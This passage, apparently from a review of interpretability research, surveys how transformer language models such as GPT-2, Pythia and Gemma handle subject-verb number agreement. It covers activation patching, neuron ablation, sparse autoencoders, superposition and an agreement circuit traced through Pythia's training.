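A transformer keeps a separate list of values for each word, so it does not have to carry the subject's number from word to word as an LSTM does. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from the lists of earlier words into the current word's list, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each list separately. In "the boy near the cars", the number of "boy" can stay in the list for "boy" until a head copies it into the list for "cars", where the model predicts the verb, so no neuron has to protect the number from "cars" as unit 988 does in the LSTM. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a head that does this copying in a transformer called pythia-1b. Particular neurons might still mark "boy" as singular, or raise the probability of "greets" after the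 number has been copied.

### Patching one neuron at a time

Activation patching measures how much a neuron contributes to the choice of verb. It needs two openings that differ only in number, such as "the athlete" and "the athletes":

1. Run the model on "the athletes" and record the neuron's value.
2. Run it on "the athlete", but set this one neuron to the recorded value.
3. Compare the probabilities of "confuse" and "confuses" with those from an ordinary run on "the athlete".

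Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, used this method on transformers. They define *y* as the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and a neuron's effect as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}}}{y_{\text{original}}} - 1.$$

Suppose that after "the athlete" the model gives "confuses" a probability of 0.080 and "confuse" 0.002, so *y* is 0.025. If patching raises *y* to 0.030, the neuron's effect is 0.2. Changing the whole subject to "the athletes" might raise *y* to 20, a total effect of 799.

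Unlike zero ablation, patching gives the neuron a value it takes in a similar sentence. It also preserves whatever the neuron does that is unrelated to number. But like removing single units, it can miss a number code spread over many neurons.

### The first results, from 2021

Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2, with 6 to 48 layers, and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They extended the sentence templates of Lakretz and colleagues to cover six structures, with 300 openings for each. In two of the structures, the verb directly follows its subject. In the other four, one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates them.

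When subject and verb were adjacent, changing the subject's number had a total effect of 1,000 to 5,000 in GPT-2. Adverbs increased the effect and attractors reduced it. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects. These figures are averages of ratios, so a few sentences on which the model is extremely certain can dominate them. GPT-2 Medium preferred the right verb more strongly for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that its default is the plural, whereas the Gulordava network's default is the singular.

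They then averaged the effects of the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects grew up to the top layer when the verb directly followed the subject. When even one adverb came between them, the effects peaked in the bottom layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these models have separate mechanisms for short- and long-distance agreement, as Lakretz and colleagues had concluded about the LSTM.

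Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The paper does not specify at which word the experimenters patched the neurons, but the zero effect in the last layer suggests that it was the subject. In that layer, a change at "athlete" can affect only the model's prediction of the next word, since there is no later layer in which an attention head could carry it to another word. The effect on the verb can therefore be large if the verb comes next, but it must be zero if an adverb comes first, whatever mechanism the model uses. XLNet showed this second pattern for every structure. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this to its training on shuffled word orders, but XLNet also predicts each word from a separate placeholder, so a change at the subject in the last layer could not affect the prediction of the verb.

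Different structures relied on the same neurons to varying degrees. Finlayson and colleagues scored how similar the structures were, using features such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of a relative clause. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24, similar structures shared more of their top neurons. They chose this layer because it matched their scores best, so the result overstates how closely the model as a whole matches linguistic intuition.

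Patching attention heads gave no consistent results. This is to be expected if the experimenters patched which words a head copies from and not what it copies, because a head should copy from the subject whether the subject is singular or plural. Setting heads to zero was more informative. In GPT-2 Small, one head in the bottom layer mattered in every structure, and it always copied from the second word of the opening. That word is the subject in most of the templates, so the head could support a rule based on position, like the first-noun rule that researchers had suspected in LSTMs.

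### Five languages

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, extended the method to French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested a multilingual BERT, a BERT-type model for each language, and XGLM, which predicts the next word in many languages. They again found different patterns across layers for short and long distances between subject and verb. BERT predicts a verb from a placeholder even when the subject is adjacent, so where the patching is done cannot explain every difference between the two patterns.

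Mueller and colleagues compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each structure. In English, many of these neurons recurred across structures, but almost none mattered for common word pairs such as "coaxial cable" or for plausible descriptions such as "red apple". The overlap across languages was much lower. It was still above chance in XGLM, but mostly not in the multilingual BERT.

They also patched neurons in growing groups, starting with the strongest. For English sentences with an adjacent verb, they recorded what share of neurons it took to match the effect of changing the subject itself. The share was 1.0% in BERT, 4.5% in XGLM and 17.5% in GPT-2. BERT's true share may be smaller, because 1.0% was the smallest group they tried.

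When a relative clause with a singular noun came between subject and verb, almost every additional group of neurons in XGLM increased the effect. Mueller and colleagues conclude that long-range information is spread over most of the model's neurons, while short-range information is more concentrated. The Gulordava network, by contrast, had two units for long distances and at least ten for short ones. The two architectures store number differently, which may explain the contrasting results.

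### Neurons that respond to several kinds of agreement

In English, verbs agree with their subjects, determiners agree with nouns ("this book", "these books"), and reflexive pronouns agree with the noun they refer to ("the girl saw herself"). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same neurons for all three. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence. BLiMP covers 67 grammatical constructions with 1,000 pairs each.

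For each construction, they selected neurons as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences of every pair and record each neuron's value at the end of the sentence.
2. Drop the sign of the value, so that −0.8 counts as 0.8.
3. For each neuron, compute how clearly the correct and incorrect sentences differ.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the highest score.

The score in the third step is Welch's *t*, the difference between the two averages divided by its uncertainty:

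$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{correct}} - \bar a_{\text{incorrect}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{correct}}^2/n + s_{\text{incorrect}}^2/n}}.$$

Here *s*² is the variance of the neuron's values and *n* is the number of sentences of each type. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 3,072 values each, or 86,016 in all, and the method selects 1% of them, or 860. The experimenters chose this percentage in advance, so it is not an estimate of how many neurons the model needs.

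The procedure finds neurons that respond to a grammatical error, which are not necessarily the ones that encode number. A neuron that stays at +1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one has the same value in "the boy greets" and "the boy greet", so the test would miss it. Because the procedure drops the sign, it also misses any neuron that switches from +1 to −1 when the verb is wrong. It would probably have missed unit 815 in the Italian LSTM, which stores singular and plural with opposite signs.

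The selection is at least stable. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split a construction's sentence pairs in half and used each half to select neurons, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their members. Sets from a control that compared correct sentences only with other correct sentences shared 1%, the same as expected for random sets.

To test whether the models depend on these neurons, the researchers set the neurons to zero and measured accuracy on sentence pairs not used to select them. The table gives the average drop in accuracy over the 67 constructions, in percentage points.

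| Model | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.92 |
| Falcon3-3B | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.91 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 |
| Average | 7.61 |
| Average for random neurons | 1.68 |

Gemma and Mistral account for most of the average drop. Without them it would be 3.9 points, and removing the neurons has little effect in DeepSeek. Removing 5% of neurons instead of 1% lowered the score by 15.17 points, but removing a random 5% lowered it by 12.72, so most of the drop at that size has little to do with which neurons are removed.

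As a second check, Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the ablation with a mean instead of zero. They describe this mean as the value that a unit typically takes in grammatical sentences, but the check is weaker than that suggests because they used one mean for all neurons in all layers. That value is not typical of any particular neuron, and it was close to zero in most of the models. With this mean, ablating the selected neurons lowered performance by 7.88 points and ablating random ones lowered it by 5.82, so the gap shrank from about six points to two.

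The main result concerns overlap. The next table gives the average share of selected neurons that two constructions have in common.

| Kind of agreement | Overlap between constructions of this kind |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.9% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% |
| Reflexive pronoun and noun | 23.1% |

The overlap was 15% to 23% between different kinds of agreement, but only 6% to 8% between agreement and other constructions. Most other BLiMP categories, such as quantifiers, did not show this higher overlap within the category. No neuron in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 constructions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models.

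One of the study's controls counts against the stronger form of this conclusion. It replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, making the sentence odd but still grammatical. The neurons that responded to these odd words shared 13.3% with the agreement neurons. This overlap is close to the lower figures for two kinds of agreement and well above those for other grammatical constructions, so some of the shared neurons may respond to any unexpected word. A better test would remove the neurons selected for verbs and check whether the model also fails on "this book" and "these books". The study reports ablations only for a construction's own neurons, and it acknowledges that the evidence for shared neurons is mainly correlational.

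They repeated the comparison in Russian and Chinese with Gemma. Agreement constructions again tended to share neurons within each language. Russian agreement shared 10.0% of its neurons with English agreement, and Chinese agreement shared 2.2%, not far above the 1% expected by chance. Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects, so the Chinese sentences tested pronouns and the classifier words that go with nouns.

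They also compared 57 languages on subject–verb agreement. Languages with more similar grammar shared more neurons, and in a set of 90 languages the overlap ranged from none for Tamil and Breton to 71.8% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Closely related languages also have similar words, and the study does not separate the effect of similar words from that of similar grammar.

### More features than neurons

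All these studies assume that single neurons are sensible units to look for, which many researchers doubt. Their main reason is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property such as "plural noun", and the model represents it as a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons.

Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

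| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: plural noun | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B: French text | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| C: legal vocabulary | −0.50 | −0.87 |

If only B is present, the neurons take the values −0.50 and 0.87. The model reads off each feature by multiplying these values by the feature's row and adding the results. This gives −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C, so a model that ignores negative readings recovers B exactly. If A and B occur together, both readings fall to 0.5. The scheme works well only if features rarely occur together, which is true of most features in text.

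Neuron 1 changes with all three features, so setting it to zero disrupts all of them. An experimenter looking for a "plural neuron" would find one that also changes with French and law. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also list this limitation and note that other ways of dividing up the activations might reveal structure that single neurons do not.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It learns a much larger set of directions and rewrites each list of activations **x** as a sum of a few of them:

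$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}.$$

Each **v** is a learned direction, and *f* is its strength, which is zero for most directions at any one word. The term **b** is a constant, and **ε** is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

### Circuits of features and circuits of neurons

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to find circuits for agreement in Pythia-70M. Their autoencoders have 64 features for every value in the original list, so they estimate the effect of patching each feature, because patching them all separately would take very long. If a feature is at 0.2 after "the teacher" and 1.0 after "the teachers", and each unit of increase raises the preference for "are" by 0.5, patching the feature should raise that preference by about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. One backward pass through the model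 gives these rates for all features at once. For accuracy, they use a method called integrated gradients, averaging the rate over ten steps between the two values, much as Lu and colleagues did for the LSTM.

They keep the features with the largest estimated effects and set everything else to its average. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference *m* for the right verb that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

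If the right form scores 4.0 higher than the wrong one in the full model, 2.2 higher in the circuit alone, and 0.4 higher in the model with everything averaged, faithfulness is (2.2 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4), or 50%.

On average over four sentence structures, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of Pythia's preference, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favours the features, because one error term can stand for a list of values that the autoencoder did not reproduce. Marks and colleagues point this out, and performance collapsed when they removed the error terms from the model's running list of values.

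They also examined in detail a circuit for agreement across a relative clause. Some of its features detect the subject's number, others detect the start of a phrase or clause that describes the subject, and others promote singular or plural verbs. The circuit overlaps considerably with the one for prepositional phrases. The relative-clause circuit has 86 parts but a faithfulness of only 21%, so this account leaves out most of what the model does on those sentences.

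Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the earlier comparison used the wrong neurons. An MLP first computes a long list of activations, applying a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes them into a shorter list of outputs. The separate processing favors distinct roles for individual activations during training, but those roles can be lost when the MLP mixes them. Lakretz and colleagues had a similar idea about LSTMs, where each gate acts on a single unit.

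Arora and colleagues tested this on the same four structures with Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M. Circuits of MLP activations were about a hundredth the size of circuits of MLP outputs, but they were still somewhat larger than circuits of features until the researchers also replaced integrated gradients with RelP. This method computes the rates in a simplified copy of the model whose nonlinear parts stay fixed. With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

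| Study | Model | Parts | Size of circuit | Preference explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | features and error terms | under 100 | most |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | neurons | about 1,500 | half |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | neurons inside the MLPs | about 200 | nearly all |

The rows come from different models, so the fairest comparison is within Llama, where neurons and features did about equally well. Two Gemma models gave similar results, though with integrated gradients alone the neurons came close to the features but didn't match them. *RelP* (2025) reports that the newer method also makes neuron circuits more faithful in Pythia-70M, so part of the gap that Marks and colleagues found was due to how they ranked the neurons.

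The argument also affects the older results. Mueller and colleagues count 25,600 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, with 1,024 for each of the 24 layers and 1,024 for the input. That number per layer matches the width of the mixed lists, not the longer lists inside the MLPs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also used the mixed lists. Agreement may therefore look more spread out in these three studies than it would inside the MLPs.

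Some of the neurons that Arora and colleagues found are easy to interpret. In sentences like "the secretaries near the cars have", neurons in the middle layers respond to the subject's number at "secretaries" and "near", and neurons in late layers respond to the verb's number at "cars". This is as expected if attention heads copy the subject's number to the last word before the verb.

Superposition is still possible in a small circuit, because each of its 200 neurons may also serve unrelated tasks. In a study by Marks and colleagues, people rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, although these neurons were not the activations inside the MLPs. The figure of 200 is also not directly comparable to the LSTM's two units, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron again at each word where it matters, whereas an LSTM unit counts once for the whole sentence. Arora and colleagues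 acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

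## An agreement circuit in Pythia followed through training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues describe an agreement circuit of one attention head and 18 neurons in pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters. They also examined copies of the model saved earlier in training and found that it learned agreement very early, but the neurons and heads responsible for it kept changing long afterwards. Their evidence is strong for the attention head and weaker for some of the neurons.

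### Measuring what a component contributes

The main test uses pairs of NounPP openings, such as "The guard near the doctors", that differ only in the subject's number. After each opening, the model must choose between a singular verb ("is", "was" or "has") and a plural one ("are", "were" or "have"). It gets a pair right only if it chooses correctly after both openings. A model that always chose "is" would therefore score 0%, compared with 50% under the scoring used in the LSTM studies.

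Yao and colleagues also compute an agreement gap, which measures how strongly the model prefers one form. Let *b* be an opening, *s* the same opening with the subject's number changed, and *v* with index *b* or *s* the verb form that fits each. The gaps, averaged over all pairs, are

$$G^{b} = \ln\frac{P(v_b \mid b)}{P(v_s \mid b)}, \qquad G^{s} = \ln\frac{P(v_b \mid s)}{P(v_s \mid s)}.$$

In a model that agrees correctly, the gap is positive after *b* and negative after *s*. Two experiments then measure how a component affects it. In the first, the model reads *b* with the component fixed at its average over many sentences (mean ablation). In the second, it reads *b* with the component patched to its value from *s*. The scores are

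$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{\text{average}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{\text{patched}}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}.$$

Here is an invented example:

| Run | P(is) | P(are) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The key to the cabinet" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.05 | 0.40 | −2.08 |
| "The key …", component at its average | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| "The key …", component patched from "The keys …" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

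The component's necessity is (2.08 − 0.69) / 2.08, or 67%, and its sufficiency is (2.08 − 0) / (2.08 + 2.08), or 50%. With a necessity of 67%, the model still gives "is" twice the probability of "are", so it makes no error. With a sufficiency of 50%, it gives both verbs the same probability, and only a higher score would reverse the prediction. These percentages are therefore not comparable to the accuracy drops in the LSTM ablations.

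### Learning agreement early

Yao and colleagues studied pythia-1b and ten versions of a smaller model, pythia-410m, which differ only in the random seed used for training. At step 512 of the 143,000 training steps, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, pythia-1b scored 99.0% and the median pythia-410m scored 96.9%.

After that, performance was only roughly stable. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 94.8% in pythia-1b (ten wrong pairs out of 192, up from two) and to a median of 91.7% in pythia-410m, although the average gap had grown slightly in both. The errors at the end of training involve attractors.

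Michaelov and Arnett studied the behaviour of the same family of models and found an intermediate phase in which the models, having learned which form of each verb is more frequent, matched the verb to the nearest noun. With "is" and "are", this happened at around steps 128 to 512. Accuracy rose sharply in the PP condition and fell sharply in SP, as one would expect from a model that matches the verb to "bikes" in "the athlete near the bikes". All conditions improved only after this phase.

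Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn how often single words occur, then which words follow each other, then longer sequences. Verbs like "admires", which the models process as two pieces, generally went through the same phases, but later. This fits their suggestion, because predicting the second piece from the noun requires looking one step further back.

Yao and colleagues' accuracy measure cannot detect this phase because both openings in a pair contain the same intervening noun. A model that matched the verb to that noun would choose the same form twice and score 0%. The jump in accuracy before step 2,000 therefore shows when the subject began to outweigh other influences on the verb. Before then, the models may already have been sensitive to whether nearby nouns were singular or plural.

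### Fewer neurons at the subject

To find how many neurons agreement depends on, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject noun with RelP, the gradient method that Arora and colleagues had used. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons with a necessity and a sufficiency of at least 50%. They tested only groups whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the counts are estimates. The table gives the counts for some of the models.

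| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| pythia-410m, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| pythia-410m, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| pythia-410m, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In pythia-1b, the number of neurons needed fell from about 0.4% of the model's 131,072 to about 0.02%, mostly before step 18,000. After that, the number kept falling in some models but rose again in others, such as seed 9. The smaller groups were mostly subsets of the earlier ones. For example, all 21 neurons in pythia-1b's group at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000.

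The early counts could be too high if RelP ranked neurons less well early in training, since a worse ranking takes more neurons to reach 50%. Yao and colleagues tested one form of this problem by comparing RelP with a variant that also credits neurons for effects that pass through later MLPs. In pythia-1b, they took the top 1,024 neurons at all positions and measured how much necessity these added to that of the attention heads. With either ranking, the top 16 accounted for 11% to 12% of this gain at step 2,000 and 52% to 55% at the end of training. Both rankings rely on gradients, so the check is not fully independent, but it makes a ranking artefact less likely.

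Seeds 3 and 4 depart from the pattern. An earlier study of the same training runs had already singled them out for sudden setbacks during training. In seed 3, the number of neurons needed jumped at the setback, around step 83,000, and then fell again, but performance on agreement did not drop. Seed 4 had its setback around step 123,000 and lost much of its ability to handle agreement. It relearned the task but still needed 255 neurons when training ended.

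The setbacks also changed which neurons the circuit used. None of the 12 that seed 3 needed at step 50,000 were in its final group of 30, and only one of seed 4's 35 was in its final 255. Yao and colleagues infer a general pressure towards fewer neurons once a model has learned agreement. Seed 3 supports this, because it arrived at a small group twice with different neurons. For seed 4, training may have ended before it could reach a small group again. Yao and colleagues do not explain what causes the pressure, though they suggest that the large early circuit serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

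Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024) had already followed agreement circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found no such steady shrinkage. At each stage they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Its size sometimes stayed the same and sometimes fluctuated considerably. The two results are compatible because Tigges and colleagues counted attention heads and whole MLPs, so the size they measured would not change if agreement came to depend on five of an MLP's neurons instead of 500.

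### A different head takes over

Yao and colleagues also measured each attention head's necessity and sufficiency at the word before the verb, and ranked the heads by the lower of the two scores. In pythia-1b, three heads matter most. Their labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so L15 is the last of the model's 16 layers. A dash marks a head outside the top five.

| Training step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
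|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | – |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

L13 H7 gradually replaced L15 H7 while the model kept choosing the right verb. To see whether the neurons changed with the heads, Yao and colleagues patched a neuron at the subject, then patched it again while blocking the change from passing through one of the heads. Any effect that disappeared the second time must have gone through that head. Early in training, the important neurons mostly acted through L15 H7. Later, most of them acted through L13 H7, including some that had been important throughout.

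The new head, L13 H7, takes some of the subject's number from the preposition, whereas L15 H7 took it almost entirely from the subject. By the end of training, L13 H7's link to the preposition had about half the effect of its link to the subject. The subject's number must therefore have reached the list of values for "near" before L13 H7 copies it to the last word.

This change is common but not universal. Among the eight pythia-410m models without setbacks, the most important head at step 2,000 was still the most important at the end in four. A head in an earlier layer replaced it in three, and a head in a later layer replaced it in one. The leading head also changed in both models with setbacks. The evidence does not suggest that agreement generally moves to earlier layers.

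Yao and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues for the finding that a circuit's algorithm stays the same while its components change. But Tigges and colleagues tested this only on sentences that the model must complete with one of two names. For agreement, the similar roles of the two heads in pythia-1b are better evidence.

Some differences between circuits can also come from how they were found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 75 agreement circuits from five models, extracted with different samples of nouns. For each model, the circuits kept about 90% or more of its accuracy on average, but their structure differed. Circuits extracted with common nouns differed from those extracted with rare nouns about as much as circuits extracted with different samples of equally common nouns differed from each other. Such noise is unlikely to explain the change in L13 H7, because its score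 rose at every stage and the researchers used the same sentences throughout. It could have more effect on exactly which neurons a circuit includes.

### The final circuit in pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit for the fully trained pythia-1b. They started with neurons that ranked highly under RelP and added by hand a few that other analyses had suggested were important. From these 21 candidates, they dropped the three whose removal made the least difference.

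| Part | Where it acts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons, layers 1 to 12 | at the subject | respond to plural nouns |
| L13 H7 | at the last word before the verb | copies the subject's number there |
| 3 neurons, layer 14 | at the last word before the verb | favour the correct verb form |
| 5 neurons, layers 14 and 15 | at the last word before the verb | favour the wrong verb form |

The circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Mean ablation lowers the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the correct form is typically about twice as likely as the wrong one, down from about 32 times as likely. Patching brings the gap to −2.29, which makes the wrong form about ten times as likely as the correct one. When Yao and colleagues intervened on L13 H7 and all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit, the scores were only slightly higher,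 at 83% and 88%.

The head L13 H7 accounts for much of this, with a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68% on its own. The 18 neurons add 11 and 15 points, respectively. The combined scores are also a poor test of the ten neurons at the subject, because once the experimenter fixes the output of L13 H7, these neurons can influence the score only through routes that bypass the head.

A further experiment left the 18 neurons alone and replaced the values of the other neurons in those layers with values from sentences whose subject had the opposite number. The gap hardly changed, which is good evidence that the other neurons contribute little. It does not show that the ten subject neurons supply the number themselves, because the subject's word vector, which already distinguishes "guard" from "guards", was also left unchanged. Yao and colleagues call the ten neurons amplifiers, which fits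 the evidence better than calling them the source of the number.

### Plural or not plural

At this stage, the ten subject neurons have much higher values for plural nouns than for singular nouns, whose values are close to those for words that are not nouns. Yao and colleagues recorded the neurons' values for 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and for 144 other words, such as verbs and adverbs. The neurons' averages ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 for plural nouns, were all about −0.1 for singular nouns, and were between −0.11 and 0.01 for the other words.

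This is partly because the models' activation function, GELU, never gives a value below about −0.17, so a single neuron cannot represent singular and plural with equally strong opposite values. Some neurons could still respond to singular nouns and others to plural ones, yet all ten in the circuit respond to plurals. The singular therefore seems to be the default here, as it was in the Gulordava network.

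The model later turns the absence of a plural signal into a separate signal for singular verbs. Just before the verb, one neuron in layer 14 averages 2.88 after plural subjects and about zero after singular ones, and it promotes "are", "were" and "have". Another averages 1.67 after singular subjects and about zero after plural ones, and it promotes "is", "was" and "has".

These neurons are one-sided, like units 776 and 988 in the LSTM, so mean ablation both removes information and adds a false signal for the other number. The false signal causes part of the drop in the gap.

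Setting all five neurons that favour the wrong form to their averages increases the agreement gap by about a quarter. Yao and colleagues do not explain why the model has these neurons. They kept them in the circuit because they wanted to describe the mechanism, not just find the neurons that help most.

### One direction inside the head

L13 H7 produces a list of 256 values, which Yao and colleagues call *x*. They trained a search to find the single direction *v* along which swapping values between the two openings of a pair best changes the verb. They then replaced only the part of *x* along that direction with its average:

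$$x' = x + (\bar{x}\cdot v - x\cdot v)\,v.$$

Here *x̄* is the average of the head's output, and *v* has length 1. This change reduced the gap by 71%, slightly more than the 67% from averaging all 256 values. When they instead averaged everything except this direction, the gap grew by 4.5%.

The search chose the direction for its effect, so the effect is not surprising. The result for the other 255 dimensions is more informative, because it shows that they do not carry a second usable copy of the subject's number. This head encodes the number as a single value, about as simply as one LSTM unit does. But the value is spread over many entries of the head's output, so a search for one important entry might miss it.

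### Tests on other sentences

The researchers had found the circuit with a single sentence pattern, and they tested it on several others:

| Opening | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Openings from Wikipedia, such as "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |

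The Wikipedia test used 80 sentences from the WikiText collection and altered versions the authors wrote by hand. The circuit also worked with nouns and verbs that were not used to find it.

A further test rules out the first-noun rule, which fits all the constructed openings in the table. In "At the office, the guard near the doctors", the first noun is "office", but the model still chose a verb that agreed with "guard" or "guards", and the circuit's sufficiency was 85%. The LSTM studies included no such test for unit 1150.

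The circuit failed when an adverb came last, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Its sufficiency fell to 42%, and after patching, the model still preferred the original verb form on average. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons before the verb work only when the last word is a noun. They did not search for other neurons that might serve this role after an adverb.

The circuit also deliberately leaves out L15 H2, which still carries some of the number at the end of training, and the neurons at the preposition that L13 H7 partly relies on. It omits the first MLP at the subject too, because disabling that MLP damages the model's predictions much more generally. Yao and colleagues think this MLP may construct the number signal that the circuit passes on. The circuit therefore explains how the model moves and uses the subject's number better than how it recognises it.

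### Agreement circuits in GPT-2 and Gemma

Some searches for an agreement circuit have not found a small one. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small needs to choose "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob". He ranked the model's 144 heads by their effect, then tested them one at a time and added each one to the circuit only if it improved the circuit's accuracy. He gave all other heads values from randomly chosen sentences.

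For "Alice", 12 heads reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. For "Alice and Bob", 23 heads reached only 0.53, barely better than guessing, while the full model scored 0.88. In the hardest setting, even 125 heads reached only 0.80, compared with 1.00 for the full model.

These figures are weak evidence that agreement needs most of GPT-2. The full model is not very good at the basic task, so there is little behaviour to explain. Some of the harder settings do not test agreement. After "Alice does not", the verb is "walk", as it would be with any subject, and the past-tense setting compares "walked" with "walk". Africa distrusts conclusions from the poor scores, because adding heads one at a time can miss heads that help only in combination. He did not examine the MLPs, where Yao and colleagues found all their neurons.

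A result from Gemma 2B, a model from another family, is much closer to the Pythia circuit. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied the model on English and Spanish sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. In both languages, one head had the largest effect at the last word before the verb. This head is also labelled L13 H7, but that is a coincidence, because the label only gives the head's position in its own model.

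The head's output separates singular from plural subjects along one direction, and neurons in the MLPs after it respond to that direction. Neuron 2069 in layer 13 is the most influential in English. It promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when its value is negative. Gemma's neurons can take large negative values, so one neuron can promote both singular and plural verbs, whereas pythia-1b uses separate neurons.

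Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the direction they had found in English to the head's output while the model processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction switched plural verbs to singular ones, and the model's top predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same. This is stronger evidence of a shared code than the neuron overlap that Mueller and colleagues measured, because a direction from one language controlled the verb in another. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in two other Gemma models, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the number of the Spanish verb only when the subject was plural.

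Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five families of models. They patched each attention head to find which ones mattered in each language, then compared the results across languages. Languages whose verbs change with the subject shared more important heads with each other than with languages whose verbs do not change, such as Chinese. English fell in between, and its important heads were more like those of the first group when the task involved a form such as "speaks" than when both subjects took "speak".

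This suggests that models reuse the same heads when two languages require the same grammatical operation. But Gidi and colleagues tested only heads, and they prompted the models by naming a verb, asking for its present-tense conjugation and supplying a pronoun. A model could answer by recalling a table of verb forms. Nothing separates the pronoun from the verb in these prompts, so the study does not show whether languages share a mechanism for carrying a subject's number past another noun.

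## How the LSTM studies relate to later circuit research

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao and colleagues name the LSTM studies by Giulianelli's and Lakretz's groups among the earliest attempts to find the mechanism behind a language model's behaviour. The dates support this, but citations and published histories suggest that the studies had limited influence on later work. Researchers who later studied agreement reused the task and some of the test sentences but took most of their methods from statistics and from research on image models.

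### Single units before 2019

Researchers examined networks unit by unit long before the LSTM studies. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, suggests that the first such study was the 1986 paper in which Rumelhart and colleagues presented backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. They inspected every activation and weight to see whether the network had learned the solution a person would expect, which was possible because the network was tiny.

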